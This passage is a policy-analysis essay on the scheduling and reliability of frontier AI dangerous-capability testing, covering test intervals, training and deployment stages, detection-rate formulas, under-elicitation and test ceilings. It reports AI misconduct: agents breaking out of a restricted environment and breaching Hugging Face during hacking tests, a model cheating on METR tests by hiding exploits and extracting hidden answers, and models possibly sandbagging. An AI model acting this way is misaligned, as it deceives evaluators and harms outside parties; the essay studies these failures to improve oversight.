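The 2024 policy had the same gap between testing and publishing. Anthropic committed to publishing summaries of its capability reports when it released a model, and expected to update the public on its assessments and safeguard plans at least every 6 to 12 months. It could therefore complete a full round of tests between two updates.

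### What a shorter interval costs

A full round takes weeks of skilled work. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming due. Staff had to argue that they had identified the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause harm, and design and run tests for them. They also had to show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker couldn't get dangerous help from the model. This meant testing versions without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. Finally, they had to estimate how much the results would change before the next round, and write a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy.

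Running the model was probably the cheaper part of testing, at least in the early tests. The five autonomy tasks in Anthropic's first policy, with ten tries each and a budget of about $1,000 a try, would have cost at most about $50,000. The scarcer resource is people who can build a realistic test and get a model to perform at its best. If a round of tests takes a month and is repeated every three months, those people spend a third of the year running tests and have only the rest of it to work on better ones.

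In the first year of its policy, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay let its teams improve elicitation and produced better evaluations. The new policy doubled the calendar interval to six months. According to the changelog, the three-month schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

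The three extra days hardly mattered, because even at 35x a year, effective compute grows by only about 3% in that time. Doubling the interval was a much bigger concession, which the buffer condition can help judge. A longer interval increases *g*, while better elicitation reduces *u*, the amount by which tests understate the model. If improvements after training amount to 3x a year, as Anthropic estimates, going from three months to six multiplies the possible gain by about 1.3. The change was worthwhile if the extra time allowed testers to reduce *u* by at least the same factor.

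That is plausible, given the gaps in elicitation that Anthropic's review had found, but Anthropic gave no figures for how much the extra time improved its results. The trade-off also gets worse as post-training improves faster. If post-training improvements were worth 10x a year, as they might be with heavy use of reinforcement learning, the three additional months would multiply the possible gain by about 1.8. A company would then need much better elicitation to justify a six-month interval.

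A long interval between rounds doesn't guarantee careful testing either. Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks. They can't start until the developer gives them access, so if a model is ready late and the release date stays fixed, they may get less time. Spacing rounds further apart wouldn't give them more time unless the developer also started each round earlier or delayed the release.

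### Smaller steps and cheap screens

Testers can use their time better by running few tests while a model is clearly weak and more as it gets close to being dangerous. Early in a training run, the model is usually less capable than models the company has already tested, so another full round of tests would reveal little. The later part of the run, when the model surpasses those earlier models, deserves more attention.

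An ordinary compute rule, such as testing each time compute doubles, can put more days between tests as training goes on. In a 100-day run on a fixed set of chips, compute doubles between day 25 and day 50, and again between day 50 and day 100. The longest wait would come at the end, when the model is most capable. The gain per interval is the same, but thieves or careless users inside the company would have more days to misuse a model that nobody had tested since the last doubling.

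Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, if tests showed that a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until the next level of safeguards was ready. Suppose a developer estimates that its model is 8x below the critical threshold. After one step of 4x, the model is 2x below, so the next step has to be smaller than 2x, even before allowing for under-elicitation. At a growth rate of 35x a year, a step of 1.5x takes about six weeks, and the full round of tests at the end takes about four. The developer would be testing most of the time, and at some point it would be simpler to pause training.

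Quick automated tests can fill some of the gaps between full assessments. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a short preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a full assessment. If it wasn't, no further testing was necessary unless the Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise. Google DeepMind uses lighter evaluations for a similar purpose. OpenAI adopted "scalable evaluations" because it was releasing models more often, and planned occasional deeper investigations to check that the quick tests still worked.

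Anthropic's screen measured how much a model had improved, which is little help in judging danger unless the company already knows how far the previous model was from the threshold. OpenAI's quick tests use stand-ins for the dangerous capability. These tests can only help to rule out the capability, so under its Frontier Governance Framework OpenAI also considers slower evidence, such as expert testing and outside evaluations.

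A screen saves work only if it often shows that a full round of tests is unnecessary. If every new model is much better than the last, the screen keeps triggering full rounds and only adds a step. It is also useless when models score near the maximum, because staff could mistake a far more capable model for a minor update. The quick tests are therefore worth little without the deeper investigations that OpenAI describes, but the company specifies their timing only as "periodic".

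### Schedules in law

Company policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of that policy's February 2026 rewrite. The laws are no more specific than the current policies about how often to test.

Companies can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models should carry out lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. The Code sets no fixed numbers for these points. Developers choose them, and can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and what tools it has.

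It is stricter about reports. If a model is among the most capable on the market, the company must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or the company is about to release a more capable one. A company must also update the report sooner if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

SB 53 covers a period that release-based schedules can miss, when a company is already using a model that the public can't. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office in writing, but the law lets developers decide how often to make the assessments. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance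 Framework to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code, and its section on risk analysis says only that assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

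## At which points of training and deployment the tests run

A test can prevent only harm that happens after it. Suppose a company finishes pre-training a model in March, trains it with reinforcement learning until June, gives it to its own staff in July and releases it in October. If the company runs its tests in September, it can still keep the public from misusing the model. But thieves could have taken the weights at any time since March, and employees have already had the model for two months.

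METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer is still storing it or using it privately. Products such as cars and toys mainly endanger their users, so testing just before release suits them. METR considers pre-release tests necessary for AI models too, but wants companies to also test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

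### Before training

Before training, there is no model to test, so the developer relies on its plans and on results from earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how companies pick out the training runs that need attention. Some set a minimum amount of training compute. Models below it can skip the full assessment unless they are specialised, for example because they learn mainly from biological sequence data. For larger runs, staff consider whether the company plans a major launch, whether the design or algorithms are much better than before, and how much compute the run will need. If they expect a big advance, they can identify likely threats in advance and recommend extra safeguards, closer monitoring or changes to the training data.

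These forecasts may be wrong, but the developer can prevent every kind of harm only before training starts, because the weights don't exist yet. METR points out that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end misuse by its customers by taking a model offline, and misuse by its staff by stopping internal use, but if it stops a training run halfway, it still has weights that someone could steal.

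METR therefore recommends that companies secure their weights before they develop more powerful models, and that they avoid developing models their mitigations can't handle. In practice, companies must pay for security based on a forecast, and the best evidence available for that forecast is usually the previous model's test results. If that model reached the alert threshold, the company has good reason to put stronger security in place before it starts the next training run.

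### During pre-training

The first checkpoints appear during pre-training, but they are hard to test because the model has learned to continue a text and little else. If testers ask it to find the flaw in a program, it may respond with more questions of the same kind, as if it were continuing an exam paper. It may already have much of the knowledge it needs, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions, use tools and work through a long task. Testers can therefore infer very little about the finished model from a low score. The Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmark results may be uninformative before fine-tuning, and says that testing models during training needs more research.

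One remedy is to briefly fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on examples of following instructions and using tools, then test the copy while the main run continues. This takes far less work than the full later training but brings out only some of the capabilities that training would. If the copy reaches the alert threshold, the finished model almost certainly will too. If it doesn't, the developer still has to estimate how much the rest of the training will add.

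To estimate how the finished model will score, the company can compare a copy of the partly trained model with a copy of the previous model made at the same stage and fine-tuned in the same way. Suppose the new copy solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, while the previous model's copy solved 12% and the finished previous model solved 45%. The rest of the training multiplied the previous model's odds (successes divided by failures) by six. If it does the same for the new model, the finished version will solve about 60% of the tasks. With an alert threshold of 50%, the company would know months in advance to expect an alarm.

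The figures are illustrative. The method depends on the later training staying the same, but companies keep changing that training, especially the reinforcement learning. If improved training multiplied the odds by twelve instead of six, the finished model would solve 75%.

Developers can also track measures that don't need fine-tuning. A common one is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers following such measures throughout training and comparing the results with those of earlier generations. Nobody can reliably infer real-world skills from improvements in perplexity or benchmark scores, but a clear break from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to test more thoroughly. An unexpectedly poor result can be a reason too, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

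A model in pre-training doesn't yet use tools or act for anyone, so the main danger at this point is theft. A thief could fine-tune the unfinished model just as the testers did. The quick fine-tune therefore gives the developer a first idea of what a thief could do with the weights, while there is still time to tighten security for the rest of the run.

### During reinforcement learning

By this stage the model can follow instructions, and testers can give a checkpoint the same tasks they will later give the finished model. The finished model will usually score at least as high, since the rest of the run is meant to improve it. Testing several checkpoints can also show that one skill is improving much faster than the others, which general measures from pre-training might miss. If the results are bad, the developer can still stop the run or change what the model is learning, and can prepare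 safeguards before any employee uses the model for real work.

Models now run code and use tools to complete their training tasks, so they can cause harm during training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks are now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". A test once every few weeks can't stop a harmful action that takes minutes, so developers also need to monitor the training run as it happens.

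OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misaligned behaviour from one training step to the next and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. These signs concern what the model tends to do. A model could become very good at hacking without producing any of them, so they can't replace a capability test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The accompanying guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

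How early a company has to test also depends on what it has promised to do with the result. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model at its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI can therefore test for the High level shortly before deployment, but it has to test for the Critical level during training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

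Outsiders have had some access to unfinished models for years. More than 100 external testers worked with snapshots from different stages of GPT-4o's training for several months before its release, according to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to give four outside organisations checkpoints and other internal material as their work requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will concentrate on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They may show whether OpenAI could catch a misbehaving model in training, but they are not designed to measure how close a model is to a capability threshold.

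### Before internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that competition may lead them to release less to the public. By the time a model is ready for internal deployment, it has had most of its training, so a test result should be close to the finished model's score. A bad result at this point can still prevent misuse by employees and sabotage by a misaligned model that would otherwise get access to the company's systems.

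Internal deployment is riskier than training because the model can be given access to more systems. OpenAI's staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety measures. A model that did no harm in a closed training environment might do harm with these connections, so testers should test it with the same kinds of access, or a realistic imitation, before employees use it.

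The public is unlikely to notice if a company skips testing a model it uses internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where companies must send trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. Internal use of an AI model produces no comparable signal. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how METR has started to assess some models while only their developers' staff can use them.

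Under Google DeepMind's current framework, a model can need safeguards before the company has to run the test that would show this. Once the company finds that a model has reached a critical threshold, it must adequately secure the weights, even if it only wants to continue development. For the thresholds on AI research, it must also reduce the risk from high-risk internal uses to an acceptable level. But the framework requires a full assessment only before the first external release, and leaves tests during development to the company's judgement. Google DeepMind could therefore comply with the framework and still learn just before release that the model had needed better security for months.

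Testing before internal deployment would not take much time. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that testing for the specific skills that are bottlenecks to causing a harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the results need more investigation. For a model that shows a large jump in capability, it suggests developers give only essential teams access until safeguards and monitoring are in place.

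Even so, the tests will miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. The model had been back in use for several weeks when the post was published.

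OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, and that limited, monitored use should follow the tests. This is sensible for failures staff can notice and undo. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about reversible deployment, but adds that it mainly helps with risks that grow gradually. If the first failure is severe, pausing access afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

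### When the test itself does the harm

Earlier tests carry their own risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites the breach as evidence that some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during testing before release. Tests scheduled between training and release could not have prevented this harm, because it happened during such a test.

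Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is risky almost by design. Testers give the model tools, plenty of time and a goal such as breaking into a computer, and they often use a version without safety training so that it won't refuse. Better elicitation makes the test more like the dangerous behavior it is supposed to prevent. The developer therefore has to contain the model before the first demanding test, although it may not know how much containment the model needs until it has the results.

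A developer can start with tasks that need no network connection and assume that the new model will score at least as high as the previous one. If the previous model was already near the alert threshold, staff should assume that the new one is dangerous until the tests suggest otherwise. They can also use checkpoints to look for weaknesses in the test environment, which The Indian Express lists among OpenAI's proposals for safer training.

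Monitoring gives some protection if containment fails. OpenAI later tested an upgraded monitoring system on a simulation of the July incident. The system could have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, made after it knew what had gone wrong, so the system might take longer to notice something new. Even so, a 30-hour warning would give the team plenty of time to switch the agents off.

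### Before release

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, drew a broader conclusion from such risks in a post quoted by Axios: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He is probably right about harm that a misaligned model causes on its own, but most people who might misuse a model can't access it until the company releases it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only with wide deployment, so companies can wait until closer to release to test for it.

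At this point, testers can also examine the final model, with and without its safeguards, and don't have to guess what further training will add. If the model turns out to be too dangerous, the company can withhold it, restrict access to it, or strengthen its safeguards before release.

If an alarm comes a week before launch, the developer has too little time to build new safeguards unless it is willing to delay the launch. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testing earlier helps developers plan safeguards and may reduce the total amount of testing.

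Delaying the release also doesn't reduce the risk of theft or internal misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a model unless the company also delays its development and internal deployment. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public for four months when the post appeared. If a company keeps training and using a model during such a delay, the risks inside the company keep growing while the public sees only the company's caution.

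### After release

The weights of a released model don't change until the developer updates them, but people can learn to do more with the model. Someone can connect it to a command line so that it carries out an attack it could previously only describe. Fine-tuning on a few thousand specialised examples can improve a particular skill or weaken the model's tendency to refuse. More running time lets it correct its mistakes and try again. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, which is enough for an attacker who can recognise the successful attempt.

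A test result goes out of date even if the model stays the same, because people find new ways to improve its performance. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing its models with the kinds of tools and running time that other people are likely to add. That covers methods its testers can foresee, but not a training technique published a year later.

How a developer can respond to a bad test result after release depends on where the weights are. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for misuse, remove a tool, block an account or take the model offline, so a new test can still prevent further harm.

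The company has none of these options with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It can take down its download page, but it can't delete the copies other people have made or stop them from removing the safeguards. If a later test finds a danger, the company can at most warn potential victims and governments to prepare. The test before release has to allow for every improvement users might make for as long as the model remains useful, so an open-weight model needs a much wider safety buffer than the same model on a company's servers.

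When a released model is updated, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 requires a new full assessment only if the gain in capability is material and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Suppose the company released a model because it failed every simulated attack. The company would have to reassess the model if an update made it much better at long programming tasks, since it might then succeed at some of those attacks, but not if the update made it much better at translating poetry.

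Google DeepMind usually checks for such gains after a post-training run, so it might not check if it gave a released model a powerful new tool without further training. OpenAI's EU commitments explicitly cover that case, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI has to revise its safety report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk, but it could revise the report without running all the tests again.

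## How likely an imperfect test is to notice a crossing

A developer can run its tests at all of these points and still not notice that a model has crossed a threshold. The tasks may leave out the skill that matters, or the testers may fail to get the model to show it. The buffer condition allowed for this with a fixed distance, *u*, between what a model can do and what its score suggests. In practice that distance varies from one round to the next, partly by chance, so a developer also needs to know how likely its tests are to miss a crossing, and for how long.

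*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) works out how both depend on the quality of the tests. Its numbers are only illustrative, but readers can use its formula to compare a test suite that is weak at every level with one that is strong up to a certain level and poor above it.

### From test sensitivity to the chance of a miss

Bova and colleagues place all dangers on a single scale, *y*, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. An AI model has a true level, *y*ₜ, that nobody can observe directly. Each test checks for one level. The model always fails tests above its true level and may also fail tests at or below it, for instance because the testers gave it the wrong tools.

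The testers' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which the model passes a test. Under these assumptions, a model can pass only if it has the capability, but it may fail despite having it. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true level.

The test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which the tests reveal a capability at level *y*. (It is unrelated to the *r* in the buffer condition.) If we cut the scale into slices 0.01 wide, a sensitivity of 2 means that a model has about a 2% chance of passing a test in each slice within its reach. The chance that it passes no tests over a full unit, or a hundred slices, is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

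For the estimate to come out at *ŷ* or lower, the model has to fail every test between *ŷ* and *y*ₜ. Multiplying the chances of failure in all those slices, and making the slices ever thinner, gives

*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ.

Bova and colleagues derive this from a differential equation. For *y* to be the highest level passed, the model must pass at *y*, which happens at rate *r*(*y*), and at no higher level, which has probability *F*(*y*). The probability density is therefore *f*(*y*) = *r*(*y*)*F*(*y*). Dividing by *F*(*y*) shows that *r*(*y*) is the slope of ln *F*(*y*), and integrating up to *y*ₜ, where *F* equals 1, gives the formula. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the formula simplifies to exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *ŷ*)).

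The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. It is negative here because the tests can only underestimate the model's level. With constant sensitivity, the bias settles at about −1/*k*.

For a threshold at *y*\*, a miss means the estimate is still below *y*\* when the true level is above it. The probability of a miss is the same exponential, with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ. The detection lag ends when the estimate first reaches *y*\*. Bova and colleagues measure the lag in steps of progress, each of which raises the true level by one unit. If a step takes three months, a lag of half a step is about six weeks. If progress is twice as fast, the same lag is about three weeks, but the model has gone just as far past the threshold.

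### Worked examples

Suppose the danger threshold is at 5 and the most dangerous possible model is at 10. With a constant sensitivity of 2, the expected lag is 0.5, and the chance of still missing the crossing when the model reaches 10 is exp(−10), or less than 0.01%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the expected lag is just over 1.5 and the chance of a miss is exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

The weaker suite does fairly well because it covers the whole scale evenly. If the model fails the tests just above the threshold, there are more tests at 7, 8 and 9, and each is another chance to detect the crossing.

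Bova and colleagues then suppose that the evaluators lacked the resources to build good tests above level 6, so sensitivity there falls to 0.1. Above the threshold, the better suite now has a sensitivity of 2 for one unit and 0.1 for the other four. Its chance of a miss rises to exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 9%. For the weaker suite, the chance is exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%.

The expected lag hides this decline. For the weaker suite, it falls from about 1.5 to 1.27 because it averages only the crossings that the tests eventually detect, and many of the slow detections have become misses. If the misses are included as crossings that nobody ever notices, the median lag roughly doubles, from 1.4 to 2.9. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings could make the same mistake of leaving out the misses.

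In another example, Bova and colleagues swap the two sensitivities, so the suite is poor below level 6 and good above it. The table gives the results for all three designs. The figures for the swapped suite are calculated from the same formula.

| Test suite | Chance of a miss by level 10 | Expected lag, if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2 throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 |
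| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 0.03% | 1.4 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 0.5 | 12% | 2.2 |

The stronger swapped suite, whose good tests are above level 6, almost always detects the crossing eventually, but it gives hardly any warning. When the model's true level is 5, the average estimate is only about 1. The model looks harmless to the developer until it is well past the threshold, when several tests give alarming results at once.

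Evaluators therefore need tests on both sides of the threshold. Tests below it give early warning, but only a pass at or above it can show that the model has crossed. Tests further up give more chances to detect the crossing if the first ones miss it. The chance of a miss also depends on where the threshold lies. If the evaluators kept the suite that weakens above 6 but moved the threshold from 5 to 8, that chance would be exp(−0.2), or 82%, however good the tests were at lower levels.

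### What this means for the safety buffer

Bova and colleagues consider a single danger threshold, but their formula also applies to an alert threshold below it. The warning has to come while the model is in the safety buffer between the two thresholds, so only tests run in that range count. With constant sensitivity *k* and a buffer of width *B*, the chance of a warning before the model crosses the danger threshold is 1 − exp(−*kB*). For a 95% chance, *kB* must be about 3. A suite with sensitivity 2 then needs a buffer of 1.5 units, and one with sensitivity 0.5 needs 6 units, more than the distance from zero to the danger threshold in the examples.

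This assumes that the developer tests continuously. If the last round of testing before the crossing comes when the model is half a unit short of the danger threshold, the better suite has had only one unit of buffer in which to trigger the alarm, and the chance of a timely warning falls from 95% to 86%. Even a wide buffer helps little if the developer runs few rounds of tests while the model is in it.

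Because good tests are expensive, Bova and colleagues also ask where a developer with a limited budget should add them. If it adds tests only near the estimated level of today's models, its errors can accumulate, because it places new tests using estimates that were already too low. If it tests only at a distant danger threshold, it can't see the trend towards that threshold. They recommend dividing the budget between the two and starting early, because a developer that starts late has to build more tests in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

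Competition can undermine this plan. Bova and colleagues simulate an industry that invests heavily in new tests, then cuts back under commercial pressure. The estimates become more accurate for a while because the early investment paid for tests of capabilities somewhat beyond those of the models of the time. Once the models outgrow those tests, the estimates become heavily biased just past the threshold. Accurate results at lower levels are therefore weak evidence that a test suite will work at the next one.

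### Where the assumptions fail

The single scale is the most obvious simplification. METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI capability, is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half of the time. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, partly because models perceive screens poorly. At that ratio, a model with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on visual tasks. No single number describes such a model, and how dangerous it is depends on which skills the harm requires.

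Developers avoid part of this problem by setting separate thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other domains. But even within one domain, tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

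Bova and colleagues also assume there are no false positives, to keep the mathematics manageable. But a model can pass a test beyond its ability by reproducing a published solution from its training data or exploiting a fault in the scoring. An estimate based on the highest pass is especially vulnerable because a single false pass can raise it. If a suite has 20 tests beyond the model's ability and each has a 2% chance of a false pass, the estimate will be too high about a third of the time. Testers can require several passes before they accept a result, but they will then miss more real crossings.

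The formula also assumes that a model's chance of passing one test doesn't depend on whether it failed the harder ones, which is wrong if all the tests share a weakness. Suppose the testers are equally likely to have found good tools for the model, giving a sensitivity of 2 throughout, or poor ones, giving 0.1. The average sensitivity is 1.05, for which the formula gives a 0.5% chance of missing the crossing between levels 5 and 10. The real chance is about 30%, because with poor tools the model tends to fail every test. Adding more tests of the same kind, or repeating the round with the same tools, would help little.

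Nobody has measured the sensitivities of a real suite either. Bova and colleagues found that they could not reliably convert the results of published evaluations, including some by METR, into values of *r*(*y*). A developer could get a rough figure by running its tests on a model that clearly has the capability and counting how many detect it, but only once such a model exists. The 41% in the example is therefore not a forecast for any company. The comparison between designs is more useful, because a lack of sensitive tests above the threshold increases misses whatever the exact numbers are.

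### How much under-elicitation hides

Under-elicitation lowers sensitivity because a model that has the capability fails the test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure under-elicitation in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools, prompting it differently, or having it produce several answers and choosing the best. For each technique, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

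Most of the techniques were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, and some more than 20x. Those that required fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In the same year, Anthropic chose a safety buffer of 6x. A single technique its testers overlooked could have used up nearly all of that buffer, and one of the best could have been worth over three times as much as the buffer allowed.

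The figures should be treated with some caution. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from other researchers' benchmark results rather than running their own experiments, and different techniques helped on different tasks. Developers also now train models to reason at length and use tools, so the models testers receive already include some of what once counted as an enhancement.

Recent measurements focus on how long a model is allowed to run, which testers usually limit by capping the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it can use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that such a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through "The Last Ones", a simulated network that AISI uses as an exercise. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million,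 every model would have failed, including those that could finish with more.

The effect also appears across larger sets of tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that some tasks required 50 million. On software benchmarks, success rates rose by about 25% when the token limit went from one million to ten million.

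A drop of eight percentage points can decide whether an alert goes off. Suppose the alert threshold is a score of 50%, and a model given enough tokens would solve 54% of the tasks. If a limit of 10 million tokens lowers the score by eight points, the model scores 46% and no alert goes off. The tasks it fails because of the limit also tend to be the long ones that most resemble a complete attack. A token limit creates the kind of test suite Bova and colleagues describe, which works well at lower capability levels but loses sensitivity near the dangerous level.

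AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. Evaluators can check whether a budget is large enough by raising it until the score levels off. But The Decoder reports that the newest models still improved above 100 million tokens, so even an expensive test may give only a lower bound on their abilities.

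Elicitation involves more than tokens. Before METR measures a time horizon, it tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that connects the model to its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and checks whether the model had enough tokens. This takes at least one to two weeks, so a developer that gives its testers only a few days is probably accepting a larger hidden gap between the model's measured and actual ability. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or deliberately perform below its ability.

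### When the tests become too easy

Better elicitation raises a model's scores, which brings them closer to the test's ceiling. METR ran into this problem in 2026, and its experience shows how a good test suite gradually stops producing useful results.

To find a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The chance that a model with horizon *h* succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* hours is

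*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%. To locate that point, the suite needs enough tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails.

In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. In March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was already near the limit of what the larger suite could measure. The Decoder reported that METR put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. In May, METR added a notice to its public tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

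Five tasks are too few to tell apart models with very different horizons. If *β* = 1, for illustration, a model with a 50-hour horizon would succeed at a 16-hour task about 76% of the time, and one with a 100-hour horizon about 86%. On five such tasks, the first would pass 3.8 on average and the second 4.3, so doubling the horizon adds only half a task. Repeating each task helps less than it seems to, because a model often gets the same result every time it tries a given task.

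When there are few hard tasks, the result also depends more on how analysts process the data. In March, METR (2026) examined this for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon on the suite, about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the estimate to about 7 hours, mostly because of five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, so the drop probably reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

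In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, though it had actually failed some. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and reached a 50% success rate at a shorter task length. A measure of how close a model is to danger shouldn't fall when the model improves, but it can if mistakes on easy tasks affect the estimate as much as results on hard ones.

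METR found that most reasonable alternatives stayed within its published confidence intervals, but only because those intervals were so wide. It considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

AISI reached a similar point with a suite that tests hacking directly. The suite's longest task takes a person 12 hours. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI therefore had to choose between under-eliciting the models and hitting the test's ceiling. The limit held the models back, but it gave AISI a horizon it could compare across models.

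Suppose sensitivity is 2 up to a ceiling at level 6 and zero above it, with the danger threshold still at 5. Under the formula of Bova and colleagues, a model's chance of going unnoticed stays at exp(−2), or about 14%, once it passes level 6, however much more capable it becomes. The highest possible estimate is 6, even if the true level is 10.

Such a suite can still raise an alarm if the alert threshold is below the ceiling. If the danger threshold is above the ceiling, though, the developer can't tell how much of the safety buffer is left. The next model will also score at the ceiling, so the developer can't use the change in scores to estimate how fast models are approaching the danger threshold.

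### When a model cheats

METR had a different problem in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in its tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software.

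The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
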